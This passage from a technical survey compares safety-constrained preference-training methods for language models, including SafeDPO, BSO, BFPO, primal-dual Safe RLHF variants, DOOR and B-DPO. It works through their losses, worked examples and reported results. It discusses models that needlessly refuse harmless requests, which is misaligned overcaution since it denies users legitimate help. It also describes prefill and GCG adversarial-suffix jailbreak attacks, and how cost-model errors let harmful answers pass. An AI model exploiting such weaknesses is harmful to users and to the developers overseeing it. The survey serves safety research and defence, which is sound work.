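Kim and colleagues reply that this is consistent with a hard constraint, because excluding unsafe responses can make a model cautious in borderline cases. But if all the likely responses to a prompt are safe, the constraint removes nothing, and the exact optimum is the policy that ordinary RLHF would give. The extra refusals more likely come from generalization. The swapped pairs train the network to prefer a cautious answer to an informative one, and this preference extends to prompts with similar wording.

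Five human annotators judged two answers to each of 100 test questions. They labeled 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% of the reference model's, and 49.9% helpful, compared with 86.8%. Some of the drop in helpfulness comes from the instructions, which told annotators to call an answer unhelpful if it declined a harmful request and offered something better. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score of all the methods, apparently because GPT-4 tends to rate harmful answers as unhelpful.

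### BSO: the margin as a penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic with no derivation behind it. They start from the policy that is optimal for the reward r − M·h, in which each unsafe response loses a fixed M. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities under this policy is

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · e^(−M(h_w − h_l)/β),

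where p is the probability that an annotator finds y_w more helpful. If a model has the right ratio for every pair, it has the right policy. Training therefore becomes density-ratio matching, a standard statistical problem in which a model learns the ratio of two probabilities. BSO (Bregman safety optimization) matches

R = e^(−(m + M(h_w − h_l)))

to the ratio (1 − p)/p in the data. It measures the mismatch by a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function g and its tangent line. Each choice of g gives a training loss,

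E[g′(R)·R − g(R) − g′(1/R)],

and all of them have the same optimum. One choice gives −E[log σ(m + M(h_w − h_l))], which has the same form as the SafeDPO loss with M = Δ. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO is a special case of BSO. The loss is also MODPO's, with the label h as the cost and M as the multiplier.

The match is exact only on the original pairs, where M has a definite meaning. In the three-response example, M = 1.29 is the margin MODPO uses at λ*, so it leaves A's probability at 50%. After the swap, B is always preferred to A, so the loss drives A's probability toward zero for any M.

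Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs, because they find that a large M makes training unstable. In the version they run, M acts like Δ in SafeDPO, changing how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Their derivation shows how a margin could arise, but once the pairs have been edited, their own margin is no less heuristic than Δ.

The first row of the table above is, in effect, a test of the derived loss on the original pairs with M = 10 and β = 0.1. The exact optimum would cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of about e^100, but the trained model gave safe answers only 51.63% of the time. When the preferred response is unsafe, the loss is −log σ(m + 10), which is almost zero at the start of training, so the model learns very little from these pairs. Editing the pairs changed the rate of safe answers by 46 points, even though both losses have nearly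 the same theoretical optimum.

BSO's practical contribution is a different weighting of the pairs. Under the logistic loss, the gradient weight of a pair is R/(1 + R), which cannot exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues want pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser to count for more, so they use the weight

(R^(γ+1) + R^(−γ))/4,

where γ controls how fast the weight grows. It equals 0.5 at R = 1, the same as DPO, so pairs with matching labels should keep their usual influence.

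The preferred settings are M = 30 and γ = 0.2. At the start of training, a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser has R = e^30, and the formula gives it a weight of about 10^15. The training code also limits the size of each update, so if the code follows the published formula, a single pair of this kind would dominate its batch of 16, and pairs with matching labels in that batch would have almost no effect. This seems to conflict with the stated aim of leaving those pairs undisturbed.

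Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. In their plots, BSO beats SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of safe answers, with a larger advantage on the smaller model. BSO also does better when DeepSeek-V4 evaluates the Llama model. On the Qwen model, they varied M from 5 to 50 and found the best balance at 30, with worse results from 40 upward. Values of γ from 0.2 to 0.5 worked, but both measures collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. They tuned both settings on the measures they report and show no similar search over Δ for SafeDPO, so some of BSO's advantage may come from tuning.

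### Suan: a loss that stops earlier

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, argue that models trained with SafeDPO and DPO refuse harmless requests and give worse answers. They trace both problems to losses that depend only on the gap between two responses. Such a loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, a problem known as likelihood displacement. They also argue that β does not reliably control how far these methods move the model from the reference model.

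Suan specifies the gradient first and works back to a loss with two parts. The preference part is

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + κ),

with κ = 1. Adding κ has the opposite effect to SafeDPO's margin, because a pair loses influence sooner. The other part, multiplied by a weight ρ, keeps both responses near their reference probabilities:

log cosh(½·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))) + log cosh(½·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

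This term is zero when the probabilities have not changed and grows as they move in either direction, so it penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability as well as in the rejected one's. Its gradient never exceeds ½ per response, so it cannot overwhelm the preference term.

The combined loss is minimized at a finite ratio between the two responses' probabilities. For example, if two responses are equally likely under π_ref, ρ is 0.1, and training can adjust their probabilities independently, the loss is lowest when the preferred response is about 13 times as likely as the other. SafeDPO's loss would instead keep pushing the probability of an unsafe response toward zero.

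Suan's loss contains no safety labels, so any safety has to come from the choice of preferred response. Suan therefore drops the zero-probability constraint rather than repairing how SafeDPO enforces it.

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested eight families of base models, fine-tuned on Alpaca data and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. They used four sets of harmful prompts, two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, and several instruction-following tests in which a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Their charts show that DPO and SafeDPO are among the safest methods but produce more needless refusals and lower-quality answers. Suan comes close to DPO's safety without these drawbacks. On Gemma 2, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred responses much less likely, a problem Suan largely avoided.

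Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings through their own experiments but ran the baselines with the default settings from their original papers. On Llama 3.1, however, they varied β for all three methods, and Suan still did better on refusals and helpfulness. Their finding on refusals is credible in any case, because it agrees with SafeDPO's own result on XSTest.

### BFPO: one ranking from two labels

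*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) (BFPO) keeps the safety labels and uses every pair. Let y_w be the more helpful response, whether or not it is safe, and let I be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − t/τ)², with t = 1.5·I(y_w) − 0.5·I(y_l) − α.

The setting τ scales the target gap, and α shifts it. With α = 0.5, the targets are symmetric:

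| More helpful response | Less helpful response | t |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative t makes the less helpful response the preferred one. The resulting order puts helpful safe answers first, then unhelpful safe ones, then unhelpful unsafe ones, and helpful unsafe answers last. Putting the helpful unsafe answers last makes sense if good instructions for a crime do more harm than bad ones. In the record about the government database, BFPO would favor response B, which the annotators also judged less harmful, while SafeDPO gets no training signal from that record.

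The squared loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short, so the policy keeps some probability on unsafe answers. The amount depends on τ. In the three-response example, with τ = 1 and equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting policy produces A about 27% of the time. A smaller τ lowers this share but also widens the gap between safe answers of different helpfulness, so τ cannot be used to adjust safety alone.

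*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO) can take its labels from the dataset or from a safety classifier. It draws equal-sized batches from a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset so that training still includes ordinary requests.

### What developers give up without a cost model

Like the sign terms in the cost loss, SafeDPO does not distinguish between degrees of harm. If the model cannot avoid minor and severe failures equally well, the loss does not prioritize avoiding the severe ones. A developer could use a larger margin for responses labeled severe in PKU-SafeRLHF, but that would again change only the speed of training.

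SafeDPO also has no adjustable threshold, so a developer cannot set it to allow unsafe answers to 2% of prompts in exchange for fewer needless refusals. The only way to move the boundary is to change the labels, for example by counting minor harms as safe. In theory, a finite M on the original pairs would set a rate of unsafe answers, but the result of 51.63% suggests that the trained model may end up far from it. Kim and colleagues defend the lack of tolerance by pointing out that even small violations can be serious in some applications. That is a good reason to want the constraint, but a weaker reason to use SafeDPO, because the trained model does not meet the constraint exactly.

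Wrong safety labels can change which response wins a pair or cause SafeDPO to discard the pair. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of responses at random, and the data contain many separately labeled copies of the pair A and B, where A is unsafe and B is safe. Both labels are correct in 81% of the copies, so B wins. In 9%, both responses are labeled unsafe and SafeDPO discards the copy. In another 9%, both are labeled safe, and the helpfulness comparison usually favors A. In the remaining 1%, both labels are wrong and A wins. Altogether, A wins 8% of the copies that remain. Without a margin, the optimal gap between the log-ratio scores is then 2.4 instead of infinite. At β = 0.1, this gap would still make A extremely rare, so random errors matter little if there are enough labels.

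Consistent labeling errors are more dangerous. If annotators consistently miss one kind of harm, such as subtly biased advice, SafeDPO treats those answers as safe and trains the model to prefer them whenever they are more helpful. A cost model learns the same mistake from the same labels, but harmlessness comparisons can partly correct it, because annotators may still rank the biased answer below a harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BSO inherits errors and biases from its labels, and that binary labels may not suit areas where harm is a matter of degree. The limitations Kim and colleagues list for SafeDPO are its reliance on one main dataset and on models of at most 13 billion parameters.

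## When training is unstable or misses its target

A claim that constrained training "converges" can mean that λ settles at a fixed value or that training at that λ produces the tilted policy π_λ, and neither guarantees the other. In the C-DPO experiment, λ settled around 0.4, but the model trained at λ = 0.4 had a lower average r − 0.4c than the model trained at λ = 1.

### How the multiplier can circle its target

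Safe RLHF changes the policy and λ at the same time. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simplified problem without a KL penalty to show how this can fail. In its smallest version, one number u describes how far the policy's expected cost is above its value at the solution, and v is λ − λ*. Excess cost raises λ, and an excessive λ lowers the cost:

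u_new = u − αv, v_new = v + αu,

where α is the step size. The solution is u = v = 0.

Suppose training starts at u = 1 and v = 0. The cost is too high, so λ rises. When the cost reaches its target, λ is well above λ*, so the cost keeps falling. λ then starts to fall too, but by the time it is back at λ*, the cost is far below its target. The pair (u, v) spirals outward around the solution because each step multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from 1 to 1.37.

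A KL penalty adds damping because it pulls the policy toward a single best answer for the current λ. If the penalty adds a term −αku to the first update, the pair spirals inward for small steps as long as k is greater than α. Large steps can still overcome the damping.

Li and colleagues give a second example with β = 0.05 and two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the first response at most 30% of the time, which is already its share under π_ref, so the correct solution is to leave the reference model unchanged. With both step sizes at 0.6, the standard updates keep oscillating. Near the solution, the oscillation grows by about 2% per step if both variables update simultaneously. The same calculation suggests that a developer could easily fix this by reducing the step size for λ to below about 0.24, or by updating λ from the cost of the new policy instead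 of the old one. The example shows that training can be unstable with a KL penalty, but it doesn't show that a new algorithm is needed to avoid this.

### Average and last-iterate convergence

With α = 0.1, the average of the first 63 points on the circle is 0.06 from the solution, although the next point is 1.37 away. This is average convergence, but a developer who deploys the final model cares more about last-iterate convergence, in which the final values themselves approach the solution.

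*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves a result about the average. Its method, PD-DPO, first trains a helpfulness model with DPO. It then trains a policy π on harm comparisons for the current λ, using the loss

−E[log σ((1/λ)·((s_H(y₊) − s(y₊)) − (s_H(y₋) − s(y₋))))],

where y₊ is the more harmful response, s_H is the helpfulness model's log-ratio score and s is the score of π. At the optimum, s equals r − λc up to a term for the prompt, so (s_H − s)/λ recovers the cost. After each round, the algorithm estimates the new policy's expected cost and updates λ.

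After K rounds, PD-DPO returns one of the K policies chosen uniformly at random. The bounds on the shortfall in the objective and on constraint violation each contain a term proportional to 1/√K, plus errors from limited data. Halving that term takes four times as many rounds. These bounds apply to the mixture of all K policies, so a developer relying on them would have to store every policy and choose one at random for each request. A single policy chosen once might violate the constraint.

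The experiments use a simpler procedure. Most models use a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and one version starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ with the Beaver cost model. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether the mixture works.

### The optimistic primal-dual method

To make the last iterate converge, Li and colleagues anticipate how the other variable is about to change. Each round has four updates:

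1. Predict the next policy by taking a step from the current one, using the previous prediction of λ.
2. Predict the next λ by taking a step from the current one, using the expected cost of the previous predicted policy.
3. Go back to the current policy and take the actual step, using the new prediction of λ.
4. Go back to the current λ and take the actual step, using the expected cost of the new predicted policy.

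In the circle example, the predictions follow the usual updates but use 2g_t − g_{t−1} in place of each gradient g_t. If the cost is still too high but falling quickly, λ rises by less than it would with g_t alone. The table gives the distance from the solution for α = 0.5.

| Update | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 3.05 |
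| Corrected for both variables | 1 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Corrected for λ only | 1 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.64 | 1.48 |

Li and colleagues prove that, when the policy can take any form, the KL divergence from the optimal policy plus the squared error in λ falls at least as fast as a constant times ρ^t, for some ρ below 1. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, that scores are bounded, and that π_ref gives every response at least some minimum probability.

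For a neural network, the proof also assumes that small changes in the weights cause small changes in log-probabilities, and that each policy update is within a fixed error of the exact one. The final model is then near the optimum, at a distance that depends on this error. The bound multiplies the error term for a single update by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 when ρ is 0.99. The assumption that every update is nearly exact leaves out much of what makes training a large network difficult.

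The experiments used Alpaca-7B, the Beaver v1 reward and cost models, and PPO. Li and colleagues corrected only the gradient for λ, so the policy update was ordinary PPO. This correction isn't enough in the circle example, as the last row of the table shows, but the KL penalty in real training can supply the missing friction. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose step sizes at which standard training becomes unstable, including 0.5 for λ, compared with the 0.01 and 0.04 used by Dai and colleagues. The corrected method met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the standard method became less safe by the end of training. This is evidence that the correction helps when steps are too large. It doesn't show an advantage over Safe RLHF at its usual settings, and no model was trained offline.

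### Offline methods that avoid the problem

Circling can happen only if λ changes before the policy has adjusted to its current value. MoCAN and PeCAN avoid it because they calculate λ before training the final policy. MODPO fixes its weights in advance, Wachi and colleagues train with several fixed values of λ, and SafeDPO has no multiplier.

Li and colleagues group C-DPO with Safe RLHF as methods that take a limited number of policy steps between changes in λ. This seems too harsh for C-DPO, which trains for 3,000 steps in each round. If every round comes close to π_λ, the loop is ordinary gradient descent on the convex function D, so it cannot circle around the solution, although it can still overshoot. In the three-response example (A is informative and unsafe, B is helpful and safe, and C is a refusal), a step size of 2 or more would make λ keep jumping from one side of λ* to the other.

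A calculated λ can be wrong because of errors in estimating D. Even with the correct λ, the result depends on whether DPO training reaches π_λ.

### What DPO needs to reach the tilted policy

The proof that DPO produces π_λ holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is enough data, the stored responses include those π_λ is likely to generate, and the network can represent π_λ.

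Developers can test whether preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model by comparing groups of three responses. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results, and the DPO optimum depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Relabeling by random draws makes this less of a problem because the new labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption then matters only for the reward and cost models. With C-DPO's shortcut of always choosing the higher-scoring response, the new labels no longer follow the model.

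The error bound for PD-DPO is too large to show how much data is enough in practice. It contains a factor of roughly e^C + e^(−C) + 2, where C is the largest absolute cost. This factor is about 150 when C is 5, and it grows exponentially because comparisons with nearly certain outcomes reveal little about the size of a score difference. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which is enormous for ordinary text. Its numerical value therefore has no practical use, but the bound still shows which errors matter.

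Safety data probably contain many comparisons with near-unanimous preferences, because one response may be a refusal and the other a set of criminal instructions. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 6.9. A developer would need thousands of labels on similar pairs to tell them apart, but at β = 0.1, fitting them exactly means changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^46 or e^69, respectively. With only one label per pair, how far the policy moves depends largely on when training stops. If it stops early, results that are exact in theory may not hold. For instance, two-step training gives the same policy in either order only if each step reaches its target.

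Coverage matters because DPO fixes only the probability ratios between responses that the data connect. Suppose the data for the three-response example compare B with C but never include A. Training would fix the ratio of B to C at about 4 to 1 and leave the probability of A undetermined. A policy that gives A 90% of the time could fit these data perfectly and have an expected cost of 0.8. The responses in PKU-SafeRLHF come from three Alpaca models, so a different model could produce harmful text unlike anything in the dataset.

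The bound for PD-DPO includes coverage terms for the optimal policy and for every policy the algorithm trains. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* removes these terms in a second algorithm, which collects new preference data during training and adds a bonus that makes poorly covered responses more likely. This gives a stronger theorem, but the method is no longer offline.

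### When both responses lose probability

The likelihood displacement that Cherednichenko and Klypa found on Gemma 2 can make a model more or less safe. Suppose β is 0.1 and training divides the probability of the safe response by e^5 and that of the unsafe response by e^15. The difference in log-ratio scores is now 1, so the loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The probability taken from the two responses has gone to other texts, which are not part of the loss for this pair. The model becomes safer but less helpful if these texts are mostly refusals, and less safe if they are new harmful answers.

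Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace the problem to DPO's gradient. DPO raises the network's raw score for the safe response and lowers its raw score for the unsafe response with the same weight, σ(−m), where m is the safe response's log-ratio score minus the unsafe response's. As m grows, the weight shrinks, so DPO stops reinforcing the safe response once it is far enough ahead of the unsafe one, even if that response is still unlikely. An update can also raise the score of a response outside the training data if the network treats it like the safe one.

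They write that training on the safe response stops once its score has risen "a bit more" than the other's. How much more depends on β. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 10% when the odds between the responses have changed by a factor of e^22. For two responses of 200 tokens, this requires a difference of only 0.11 in average log-probability per token, so a small change in the odds of each token is enough to make DPO nearly stop learning from a pair.

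Their alternative is dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), which trains on the two responses separately:

−log π(y_s | x, start of y_h) − (2/β)·log σ(−β·log(π(y_h|x)/π_ref(y_h|x))).

Here y_s is a safe response and y_h a harmful one. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the safe response, so its weight does not shrink as the gap grows. Training also puts the first few tokens of the harmful response before the safe one, so the model learns to stop partway through a harmful answer. This defends against attackers who write the beginning of the answer themselves. The second term makes the harmful response less likely. A variant, W-DOOR, puts more weight on tokens important for refusing, such as "Sorry" or "However".

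Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B for ten passes over the data and compared DOOR with several methods, including DPO with and without the added harmful beginnings. They report that attacks succeeded substantially less often against DOOR, especially attacks that supply the start of an answer or add an adversarial suffix to the prompt. DOOR addresses a different problem from constrained optimization. Its loss contains no helpfulness comparisons, and its first term makes the model imitate the safe responses in the data instead of reweighting π_ref. A separate supervised loss covers ordinary requests, and the developer has to choose its weight. A model trained this way may resist attacks better than π_λ would, but there is no reason to expect it to be close to π_λ.

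### Overfitting to one side of a pair

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for overfitting in the data. For each response, they estimated how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, and called this the model's comprehension of the response. The two responses in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair often had quite different comprehension values, and on unsafe prompts the safe response usually had the higher one.

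One study split 20,000 pairs into a half with small differences and a half with large ones, then trained a model on each half with DPO. The large-difference half produced wider score gaps during training, which would normally look like better learning. But on Mistral-7B, the model trained on the small-difference half scored 1.28 percentage points higher on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A falling DPO loss is evidently a poor measure of safety on new prompts.

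Balanced DPO (B-DPO) multiplies the log-ratio scores of the two responses by different weights that add up to 2. If the model's comprehension of the preferred response is twice its comprehension of the other, the preferred response gets a weight of 0.52 and the other gets 1.48. A further factor keeps the size of each update close to DPO's. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the models answered safely. In the GCG attack, the attacker adds a string of text to the end of the prompt, optimized to make the model comply.

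| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StrongReject | 80.51% | 84.03% | 86.50% | 92.01% |
| Qwen2-7B | GCG | 97.37% | 93.54% | 90.91% | 98.59% |
| Mistral-7B | StrongReject | 47.12% | 70.29% | 72.20% | 73.48% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 76.97% | 65.25% | 46.67% | 81.82% |
| Vicuna-7B | StrongReject | 67.52% | 78.85% | 80.51% | 85.62% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 75.35% | 90.51% | 79.19% | 90.91% |

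The Mistral results are the most worrying for constrained training. SafeDPO raised the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests by 25 points but lowered the share of safe answers under attack by 30 points. An expected cost is an average over a particular set of prompts, so a model can meet its cost limit on ordinary prompts and still be easier to attack than it was before training.

B-DPO scored highest in all six rows, but some of its advantage may come from tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose the weighting strength by its StrongReject score on Qwen2-7B, the model on which B-DPO has its largest lead over SafeDPO on that test. On this model, the weights alone raised the score from 84.03% to 85.30%, and most of the gain appeared only when they added the factor for update size. Unequal comprehension therefore explains at most part of the gain. The experiments used only the unsafe half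 of XSTest, so they do not show whether B-DPO refuses harmless requests more often.

The unequal weights also change the optimum of the loss. With weights of 0.52 and 1.48, most of β·log Z(x) no longer cancels within a pair, so π_λ no longer minimizes the loss. If a developer calculates λ with the formula for D and then trains with B-DPO, that λ is the multiplier for a different optimization problem.

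### The limits of the network

A network cannot learn a policy it is unable to represent, even with perfect data and training. Suppose a network cannot distinguish A from B in the three-response example, so it always gives them in the reference ratio of 5 to 3. It can only move probability between this pair and the refusal C. The optimal multiplier λ* is 0.646 when the policy can take any form. If this network trains to its own optimum at that λ, it gives A or B 90% of the time and its expected cost is 0.126, above the limit of zero. The correct multiplier for this network is 1.3.

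Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, analyze this parameterization gap using a number ν that measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. For a nearly optimal λ, they bound both the loss in the objective and the error in the constraint by amounts proportional to √ν, so halving the bound requires making ν four times smaller. Because ν is hard to measure for a large language model, developers can't use the theorem to predict how large the error will be.

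Their method, CAID, alternates between training the network for the current λ and updating λ from the result, a loop similar to C-DPO's. Huang and colleagues had argued against such repeated training because of the computation it requires, but a λ calculated only once cannot be adjusted to what the network learned. In the example, the measured cost of 0.126 would make the next λ larger, and further rounds would bring λ toward 1.3.

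Zhang and colleagues compared training in one round with training in several for safety margins from 3 to 9. The one-round models fell short of small margins and exceeded large ones. The parameterization gap need not be the cause. Using too few responses per prompt also makes the calculated λ too large for strict margins, which would explain the overshoot, and incomplete training could explain the shortfall. Training in several rounds helps with errors from all three sources, as long as the cost measurements are accurate.

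Not all of the extra rounds have to start from scratch. The adaptive version of PD-DPO continues from its λ = 2 model, and it scored significantly better after less than an hour of further training on four GPUs. But more rounds can only correct λ. In the example, the network at λ = 1.3 returns the reference policy, with an objective of 1.3 instead of 1.354. A developer would need a network that can distinguish A from B to recover the difference.

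## Checking whether the trained model meets the constraint

Even with a correct λ, the trained network can miss the limit, so developers have to measure what they trained. The statement "this model meets the constraint" can mean four different things:

- The ideal policy π_λ* meets the limit. This is a mathematical statement about a distribution that training may not reach.
- The trained model's average cost is within the limit according to the learned cost model.
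- A judge that played no part in training, such as a human annotator or another language model, finds the trained model safe enough.
- The trained model does acceptably little harm on the prompts that real users send.

Each statement can be true even if the next is false. Most published evidence concerns the ideal policy or the learned cost model.

| Method | Theorem that bounds the violation despite estimation errors | Measurement with a cost model | Other judges |
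|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | No | Average cost against a limit of zero | None in the main results |
| MoCAN | Yes | Average cost against eight margins | GPT-4 win rates |
| PeCAN | Yes | None | GPT-4 win rates |
| Two-step training | Yes | None | GPT-4 win rates |
| PD-DPO | Yes | Average cost, mostly at fixed λ | GPT-4 |
| SafeDPO | No | Share of unsafe answers | GPT-4 and human annotators |

A win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rates the trained model's answer above the reference model's. It can't show whether a model is within a limit, because the winning answer may still be harmful. Wachi and colleagues measured safety this way on 83 red-teaming prompts, and Huang and colleagues used the same GPT-4 instructions. Under these instructions, GPT-4 gives each answer a safety score from 0 to 10, with unsafe answers scoring below 5, so the same judgments could have provided the share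 of unsafe answers. GPT-4 must also evaluate "helpfulness and quality", so the safety score may not measure safety alone.

Whether a model meets the constraint can depend on who judges its answers. The cost model rated 3.1% of the SafeDPO model's answers as unsafe, GPT-4 rated 0% as unsafe, and human annotators, who saw fewer answers, rated 5.7% as unsafe. Under a 5% limit, the model would pass with either of the first two judges but fail with the human annotators.

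None of these experiments measures harm on deployment prompts. Most test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, although *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Average cost depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A model with an average cost of −5 on ordinary requests and 5 on attacks meets a limit of zero if attacks make up at most half of the prompts.

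### Predicted and measured safety

MoCAN, which calculates λ before training, has the most direct test. Huang and colleagues chose eight safety margins over the reference model, from −1.4 to 5.4, where a negative margin allows the model to become less safe. They calculated the predictions from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each and trained one model for each λ. They generated two responses to every test prompt, scored them with the cost model and computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data.

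| λ | Predicted margin | Measured margin, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction lies inside the interval for six of the eight models, in one case exactly at the upper end. For the other two, at λ = 0.50 and 0.90, the whole interval is above the prediction, so these models were safer than required. This result is impressive given how few responses the calculation uses at β = 0.1.

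The evidence that the models meet their constraints is weaker. Only the intervals at λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90 exclude a violation. At the three largest values of λ, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the required margin. Huang and colleagues describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied", which seems fair. A developer who needed more certainty could have aimed for a margin about 0.45 higher, which would bring the lower end of every interval up to the required margin if the errors stayed the same. At strict margins, this requires a large increase in λ. For example, raising the prediction from 4.54 to 5.39 meant increasing λ from 1.25 to 2.

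The errors may differ in another experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that their one-round models fell short of small margins and exceeded large ones, roughly the opposite of the pattern here. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, because each describes a single trained model.

The bigger limitation is that the same cost model supplied the scores for the prediction, helped label the training pairs and scored the test responses. The experiment therefore tests whether DPO training reaches the predicted point on the cost model's scale. If the cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, the predicted and measured margins will both be wrong but can still match.

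A large margin is also a poor indicator of the absolute level of safety. In the SafeDPO experiments, only about half of MoCAN's answers were safe at λ = 2, the value for the strictest margin in the table.

Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN satisfies its constraint, because it uses no reward or safety model. They could still have tested it, since the constraint requires the average log-ratio score from the safety model, s_S, to rise by b, and this score can be computed from just the probabilities that two available models assign to each response. Scoring the responses with the Beaver cost model would also have been informative, though a margin in log-ratios need not equal the same margin in Beaver costs.

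### The result depends on how the model generates text

Huang and colleagues generated text with top-p sampling at 0.9. At each step, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, but the theory assumes sampling from the full distribution.

In the three-response example, the optimal policy gives A (informative and unsafe) 50.0% of the time, B (helpful and safe) 40.2% and C (a refusal) 9.8%. Its expected cost is exactly zero. If each response were a single token, top-p sampling at 0.9 would drop C, because A and B account for 90.2%. The share of A would rise to 55.5% and the expected cost to 0.109, above the limit. If the model always gave the most likely response, it would give A every time.

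Real responses have many tokens, so the effect could be smaller or reversed. Either way, a measurement applies only to the sampling settings that produced it, so developers should test with the settings they plan to use in deployment.

### How much an average cost of −0.58 proves

Liu and colleagues report an average cost of −0.58 ± 16.70 for the C-DPO model at λ = 0.4, which is below the limit of zero. They averaged over 2,000 prompts with five responses each. A one-sided confidence bound shows whether an average this far below zero could be due to chance.

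Suppose that 16.70 is the standard deviation of the costs, and let ρ be the correlation between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. The standard error of the average is

16.70·√((1 + 4ρ)/10,000).

If responses to the same prompt are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 0.17. If all five responses to a prompt have the same cost, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 0.37, because the extra responses add no information. The upper 95% limit is the average plus 1.645 standard errors, so it lies between −0.31 and +0.03, depending on ρ.

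The model passes the test unless ρ is above about 0.86. That is a high correlation for separately sampled responses, so the model probably meets the constraint on this cost model and these prompts. Liu and colleagues refer to "variances" when describing the evaluation. If 16.70 is a variance, the standard deviation is 4.09 and the upper limit is at most −0.43, so the model passes easily.

A model can pass this test and still produce many harmful responses. If the costs followed a normal distribution with mean −0.58 and standard deviation 16.70, about 49% of the responses would have a positive cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objective emphasizes the expected cost more than its variance.

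The result is also sensitive to the zero point of the cost scale, which comes from the safety labels. If the cost model underestimates harm by 0.6 on average, which is less than 4% of a standard deviation, the true average is above the limit. Sampling more responses would narrow the confidence interval but would not reveal this error.

### Cost-model errors can grow during training

A cost model that is accurate on the reference model's responses can be much less accurate on the trained model's. Training moves probability toward responses with low estimated costs, including harmful responses whose costs the cost model underestimates.

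Splitting A in the three-response example into two unsafe responses, A₁ and A₂, shows the effect. The reference policy produces A₁ 40% of the time and A₂ 10% of the time. Both have reward 2 and true cost 1, but the cost model mistakenly assigns A₂ a cost of −1. Under the reference policy, the average estimated cost is −0.2 and the average true cost is 0, an error of 0.2.

A developer who uses the estimated costs to find the multiplier gets λ = 0.261 instead of 0.646.

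| Response | Estimated cost | True cost | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ (unsafe) | 1 | 1 | 40% | 50.0% |
| A₂ (unsafe, missed) | −1 | 1 | 10% | 21.1% |
| B (helpful, safe) | −1 | −1 | 30% | 23.2% |
| C (refusal) | −1 | −1 | 20% | 5.7% |

The trained policy's estimated cost is exactly zero, but its true cost is 0.421. Training more than doubled the share of A₂, because A₂ has the high reward of a harmful answer and the low estimated cost of a safe one. The error in the average cost also doubled.

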